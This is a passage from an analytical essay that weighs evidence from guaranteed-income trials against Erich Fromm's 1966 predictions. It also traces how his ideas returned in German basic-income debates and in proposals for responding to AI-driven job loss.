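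Satisfaction with work rose in the German trial, but only in the second half. This may be because a job feels better to someone who knows they could leave it, even if they never do. That would fit Fromm's picture of the employee who no longer has to please the boss, and Bohmann and colleagues found that recipients felt more in control of their lives. It is still a guess, because other changes, such as better sleep or shorter hours, could also explain the rise.

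### Did they leave their partners?

Fromm said a guaranteed income would let a woman leave her husband, and the Seattle–Denver experiment seemed at first to confirm this. Both partners could keep receiving payments after they separated, as his argument requires. The sociologists Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma reported that the payments raised the rate of marital break-up by roughly 40 to 60%. Critics of a guaranteed income treated this as a serious harm, but Fromm would have seen some of these separations as what the policy was meant to achieve.

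The finding may not be real. In 1990 the economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and concluded that the payments had no effect on marriages. Hannan and Tuma rejected the reanalysis, and the two sides never settled the matter. The original results were also odd, because the effects were largest at the lower guarantees and small at the highest. If money gives people the means to leave, a higher guarantee should lead to more separations, unless it also makes couples quarrel less.

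The American trial of the 2020s found no effect on divorce or on whether people had a partner. This is evidence against a large effect, but few participants were married and only a third lived with a partner at the start. The trial also measured only the net effect, so the payments could have ended some relationships and saved others. Recipients whose relationships ended were slightly more likely to say they had initiated the breakup. This is the kind of change Fromm had in mind, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked.

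The German trial cannot help, since everyone lived alone when it began.

### Did the fear go away?

The two recent trials disagree most about mental health. In the American trial, recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second year the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and by the end it was gone. Stress and mental health followed the same course. The standard explanation in psychology is that people get used to a higher income and start to want more. Fromm had predicted something similar for *homo consumens*, who feels poor at any level of consumption.

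In Germany, the gain outlasted the payments. Bohmann and colleagues combined mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction into one index, which rose by 0.38 standard deviations during the payments, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of a hundred people to 35th from the top. In a March 2026 update, the researchers reported that the gain was still 0.36 standard deviations 18 months after the last payment. The gain in satisfaction with income faded, as the standard explanation predicts, but the other gains mostly lasted. Recipients slept more, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, saved about a third of the money and gave away 7 or 8% of it.

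This is the best evidence so far for Fromm's psychology of abundance, in which security makes people less anxious and more generous. But people with more money can afford to give more away without any change of character. The sample was also unusual, because two million people had applied to take part and about half of the participants already supported a basic income. Participants also reported on their own feelings. Part of the measured gain came from a fall in the comparison group's sense of purpose. The researchers thought it unlikely that disappointment at not receiving the money explained this fall.

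They suggest that the two trials had different results because each German recipient controlled the whole payment, while the American money went into households of three people on average. Another possible explanation is that Germany has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. The first explanation fits Fromm's argument, because his examples depend on a payment that belongs to one person. The trials differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

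Bohmann and colleagues also think that keeping their jobs probably helped recipients. They cite the psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that employment gives people a structure for the day, social contact, status and a shared purpose, as well as a wage. Fromm similarly wrote that people suffer from inactivity. If both were right, a guaranteed income may do the most good for people who keep working.

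### What three years of payments cannot show

Everyone in the two recent trials knew that the money would stop. A nurse who might leave the profession if she had an income for life has good reason to stay if the income lasts only three years. Others may take time off while the payments last. A permanent income could therefore reduce work by more or by less than the trials did, and it would probably do more to encourage long training courses.

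The trials also put little pressure on employers. With only 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million, German companies did not have to improve their jobs to attract workers. If everyone could refuse bad work, wages and conditions might change a great deal, and Fromm's answer to Vogt depends on such a change. The trials did not test Hazlitt's warning about discouraged taxpayers either, because nobody's taxes rose to fund them. Donors supplied the German money, and non-profit organisations paid the American recipients. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that each German recipient paid about €90 a month less in taxes and social insurance, or 7.5% of the payment, but this estimate too could be due to chance.

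Fromm's larger predictions were about a whole society that had changed along with its incomes. Recipients in Dallas or Berlin who took a day off each week still had friends who worked that day, so neither his hope for a new psychology nor his fear that free time would drive people half mad has been properly tested.

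## How the essay returned in debates about basic income and AI

Fromm returned to the guaranteed income in two later books, where he was more definite about how it would work. In *The Revolution of Hope* (1968), he wrote that the payment must stay clearly below the lowest wage, and he wanted that wage to rise. In the same passage, quoted by the German labour-movement website LabourNet, he also called for higher benefits for the unemployed, the old and the sick, so that the guaranteed income would not be a humiliation.

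Fromm's rule that the guaranteed income must stay below the lowest wage matters most under a top-up. If a top-up guaranteed as much as that wage, the worst-paid workers would be no better off than people who stayed at home. Under a universal basic income, a job adds its full wage however high the payment is. Fromm's insistence on a gap suggests that he had something close to a top-up in mind, the design Hazlitt found easiest to attack.

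In 1966 Fromm had blamed resistance to a guaranteed income mostly on outdated habits of mind. Two years later he gave more weight to politics. According to Widerström, he wrote that powerful interest groups profit from the treadmill of consumption and would fight any plan to slow it. He had described this kind of conflict in 1955 but left it out of the 1966 essay. He also projected his changes twenty years into the future.

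In *To Have or to Be?* (1976), Fromm presented the guaranteed income as a way to get rid of the welfare bureaucracy, since nobody would have to prove need. He also became harsher about his critics, calling the belief that people are naturally lazy a slogan for those who do not want to give up their power over the weak. That motive may explain why some people like the belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is false.

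### Reprints and a German revival

The essay stayed in circulation through reprints. It appeared in Fromm's collection *On Disobedience and Other Essays* (1981), and the philosopher Karl Widerquist and his co-editors later made it the first chapter of an anthology of research on basic income, under the heading "Freedom". The heading suits the opening pages better than the rest, where Fromm argues that money alone does not free a greedy person. The Brazilian article *Erich Fromm e a renda anual garantida* (IHU, 2020) likewise discusses Fromm alongside the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who defends basic income as a means to "real freedom".

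German readers had a more immediate reason for interest. In the mid-2000s, a welfare reform known as Hartz IV pressured unemployed claimants to accept almost any job, and officials could cut their benefits, in extreme cases to nothing. Johach (2017), in *Das Grundeinkommen zwischen Sozialutopie und politischer Realität*, thinks it no accident that basic income reached the German public at the same time. A 2007 article in the magazine *Humane Wirtschaft* used Fromm's essay to go beyond the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which promises security to people who lose their livelihood through circumstances beyond their control. Fromm also included people who were themselves to blame.

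In 2009 the International Erich Fromm Society devoted its autumn meeting to work, laziness and basic income. Götz Werner, founder of the drugstore chain dm, gave a talk there that appeared as *Freiheit, Gleichheit, Grundeinkommen* (2010). Werner wanted taxes on consumption to pay for a basic income. Fromm had also considered taxing consumption, but only above a threshold and in order to restrain it.

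Widerström told the same meeting that Fromm was an important initiator of the debate. He had found hardly any public discussion in the first half of the century, apart from a British proposal of 1942 for a "social dividend", which Fromm probably did not know. This gives Fromm somewhat too much credit, because he mainly added the psychology. Bertrand Russell, whom Fromm named as a forerunner, had already proposed in 1918 that everyone should have a small income sufficient for necessities, whether they worked or not, and Widerström himself says that Theobald started the American discussion.

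Johach calls Fromm a key witness, perhaps the most important one, in the human rights case for a basic income, because Fromm refused to make the right to live depend on usefulness. But Johach adds that a right to an income requires someone who can be made to pay it. In a country where most people cannot live even from subsistence farming, the demand would make sense but have no prospect of success.

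Johach also finds inconsistencies, most of them in the 1955 version. Fromm thought then that the income would be cheap because only a marginal group would claim it. In a country of 50 million adults, a payment of €12,000 a year would cost €12 billion if 2% claimed it and €600 billion if everyone received it, although the state would get much of the larger sum back in taxes. Johach is surprised that nobody who wants to keep costs down has revived Fromm's way of counting. But he notes that if only some people receive the money, they presumably have to apply, and an office that takes applications can ask for reasons and turn people down. The payment would then have a condition after all, and the savings on bureaucracy that Fromm promised in 1976 would shrink.

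An application form need not do this much harm, since an office could pay everyone who fills it in. Fromm's expectation that few people would apply is harder to explain, because nearly everybody would want a payment that came on top of wages. His low estimate makes sense only if claiming the money means giving up most or all of one's earnings, which again points towards a top-up. Widerström also noticed a hint of this in Fromm's remark that very few people would be content with the minimum.

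Fromm also described the guarantee as only one step beyond existing social insurance, and Johach's criticism of this claim is stronger. Social insurance pays people who can't earn because of age, illness or dismissal. A guaranteed income also pays healthy people who could work and choose not to. Johach thinks this demand on society makes the idea utopian, more than the cost does. He describes a modern version proposed by the basic income group in Germany's Left party, which would use about half of national income to pay each adult €1,076 a month. A single person would start to lose money only above a gross income of €7,000 a month.

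The American sociologist Chancer (2024) gives the fullest recent defence in *How Fromm's Ideas Resonate Politically as well as Philosophically*. She places Fromm in the history of US social movements since the 1960s and recommends a basic income as a remedy for economic insecurity and the anxiety it causes. She answers the objection that people would stop working by arguing that they would work with more commitment and passion, and she cites experiments as well as Fromm. The cash trials refute the fear of mass idleness, but recipients in the American trial worked a little less, and the only sign of greater commitment is the late rise in job satisfaction in Germany.

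### Little trace in the debate about AI

Writers on AI rarely cite the essay. In 2017, before the current wave of AI, Johach applied Fromm's remark that a growing part of the population already had no work to digital automation. He expected networked, self-steering machines to replace workers, and added that firms would have trouble selling their goods if average wages fell. The Triple Revolution committee had made much the same argument in 1964.

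Fromm's followers have not pursued the connection far. The editors discuss AI again in *Times of Polycrisis and the Psychosocial*, the 2026 issue of Fromm Forum, the yearbook that printed Johach's article. They name AI as a threat to people's own thinking, feeling and imagining, but the articles, including Chancer's on sociology and psychoanalysis, deal with nationalism, authoritarianism and psychoanalysis.

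Some later arguments resemble Fromm's but show no sign of his influence. In *Das Recht auf Faulheit im Lichte Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), the political theorist Philip Dingeldey traces the idea of freedom from work from Aristotle to generative AI and never cites Fromm. His main authority is Paul Lafargue, Marx's son-in-law, who in 1880 demanded a working day of at most three hours. Dingeldey argues that people with fewer artificial needs would have to work less, with or without AI. He also thinks a basic income alone would leave overproduction and the tie between work and wages in place. Fromm said something very similar about homo consumens, but Dingeldey's argument comes from Lafargue.

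The philosopher Manuel Delaflor, in *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one*, wants to keep food, shelter, healthcare and energy outside the competitive economy and give them to everyone. People would work for ambition, meaning or status. This is close to Fromm's free consumption, though Delaflor includes energy where Fromm included clothing. The basic income campaigner Scott Santens (2026) warns that a society becomes brittle when people feel that one bad month could ruin them, which recalls Fromm on the fear of starvation. Almeida and Ponce Bertello (2025), in *Universal basic income as a new social contract*, ask governments to attend to the psychological side of a basic income, Fromm's subject in 1966, as well as to jobs.

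### Penthouses and dividends

The best-known current proposal is Elon Musk's. In an April 2026 post quoted by Liberty Nation, he called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. According to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, he had earlier promised that this would be "not merely basic income" and that everyone would have the best medical care, food and home. English Plus Podcast's *Universal High Income Sounds Wonderful Until You Ask Who Signs the Check* recounts that when somebody asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk answered that anyone who wanted one could have it, because the economy would produce several orders of magnitude more than today.

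Musk and Fromm both begin with abundance and separate income from jobs, but they disagree about consumption. In his argument about homo consumens, Fromm assumes that no economy in the foreseeable future could satisfy unlimited wants, and Musk in effect denies this. Increasing today's output by three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, would take about 234 years at the 3% growth that Heilbroner assumed in 1966, so Musk's prediction depends on AI speeding up growth enormously.

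Even then, the penthouse is an awkward example because it is the flat at the top of a building. Robots could build everyone a large home with a fine view, but only a few households in each tower could live on the top floor. Part of what Fromm called greed is a wish to have more than others, and no amount of output can satisfy that wish for everyone.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an "American Equity Fund". According to Arab News, it would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and pay every American adult an annual dividend. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $25 billion, or $100 for each of 250 million adults. To pay each adult $10,000 a year, the taxed companies and land would have to be worth $100 trillion in total. Altman proposes a source of funding, which Fromm left open, and his plan would give people a share in rising wealth.

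*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a basic income that rises with the economy, a feature that would have worried Fromm. If *A* is everyone's combined after-tax income before the basic income is added, and the basic income is a fixed share *u* of total disposable income, the total is *A*/(1 − *u*). With *A* at 80 and *u* at one fifth, the total is 100, of which 20 is basic income. If the economy doubles, so does the payment. Fromm wanted a decent minimum and a ceiling on consumption somewhere above it, but a payment tied to the economy sets no level of income as enough.

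Neither plan does much to meet Fromm's three conditions. Both would change what people can buy without trying to change what they want, and neither calls for anything like his new humanist outlook. The most serious omission is democracy, since a dividend gives citizens money from a company but no say in how managers run it, and a federal cheque leaves everyone dependent on whoever controls the Treasury. If wages also disappeared, people could no longer fall back on a job, so Fromm's fear of the state as a mother goddess applies better to the future Musk envisions than to the America of 1966.

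Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI suggests a "universal basic provision", which would treat access to powerful AI systems almost as an entitlement. This seems similar to Fromm's idea of free bread. Fromm's demand for democratic control would be more urgent for AI systems than for bakeries, because AI systems give advice and their owners can influence what millions of people read and think.

### Work as a source of meaning

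Musk himself has wondered whether life keeps its meaning when machines do everything better than people. In *The Abundance Paradigm*, the writer Ellen Brown (2026) says that for thousands of years work has fed families, given people a place in society and structured their days, and that many now treat a paid job as their identity. A cheque replaces the wage but not the social place, structure or identity that work provides. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) points out that economists who forecast which jobs AI will take rarely study how losing those jobs affects people's wellbeing.

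Fromm would have agreed with much of this, since he thought idle people suffer. In lectures from the 1950s he called work the liberator of man. But he distinguished activity from employment. He held that people need close relations with others, roots, a sense of identity, a chance to create, and something to believe in. Work can meet all of these needs, but a dull job under a bullying manager can frustrate them. He also thought that since the Reformation people had felt an inner compulsion to work for its own sake and had become their own slave-drivers. Someone who feels worthless without a job may therefore be suffering from that compulsion rather than from having nothing to do.

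Widerström quotes an example from the French philosopher André Gorz that tests this answer. We say that a woman has work if she teaches in a primary school, but not if she brings up her own children. Both women are active, so Fromm could say that both have what they need. But Gorz argues that we make this distinction because society recognises the teacher's job as a contribution with a fixed place in the whole. A basic income would give the mother money without that recognition. Fromm's answer is therefore incomplete unless people also learn to respect unpaid work, which is part of the change in values he asked for.

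A job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who wants it, deals with recognition more directly. But alone it keeps the threat Fromm wanted to remove, because a person who turns down the state's job still has nothing to live on. A country could offer both a job guarantee and a guaranteed income, as the national commission recommended in 1966. People could then take a public job for its company and purpose without fearing hunger if they left.

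### Is work disappearing?

The Jerusalem Post reports that Musk has said probably none of us will have a job in a benign future. *Redistributive Policies* is more careful, treating basic income as an expensive policy that might reduce productivity and work but may become necessary if machines take over all or nearly all labour.

Liberty Nation notes that companies often blame new technology for layoffs, but that some sceptics call this an excuse. Dingeldey pointed out in 2023 that every new technology under capitalism had made workers fear for their jobs, but that none had yet caused mass unemployment. He also reported the view that AI could be different because it might replace people at every skill level.

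Machines can also harm workers without reducing the total number of jobs. A clerk who loses a job to a computer might take a worse-paid one in a shop because the rent is due. This is the lack of freedom Fromm described, and a guaranteed income would help with it.

Fromm's other premise was that people resist income without work because they still think in terms of scarcity. Hartz IV is some evidence that the old rule survives in a rich country, and Johach writes that many Germans consider it immoral to pay a healthy person for doing nothing. But he also sees economic interests behind the resistance, and some opponents are worried about the consequences. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), published in the libertarian American magazine Reason, argues that AI will not create a jobless dystopia but that "paying people a lot of money not to work would". A person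 can believe that without thinking in terms of scarcity. Fromm's 1968 rule set the payment below the lowest wage because he expected resentment from workers, and he did not wait for their character to change.
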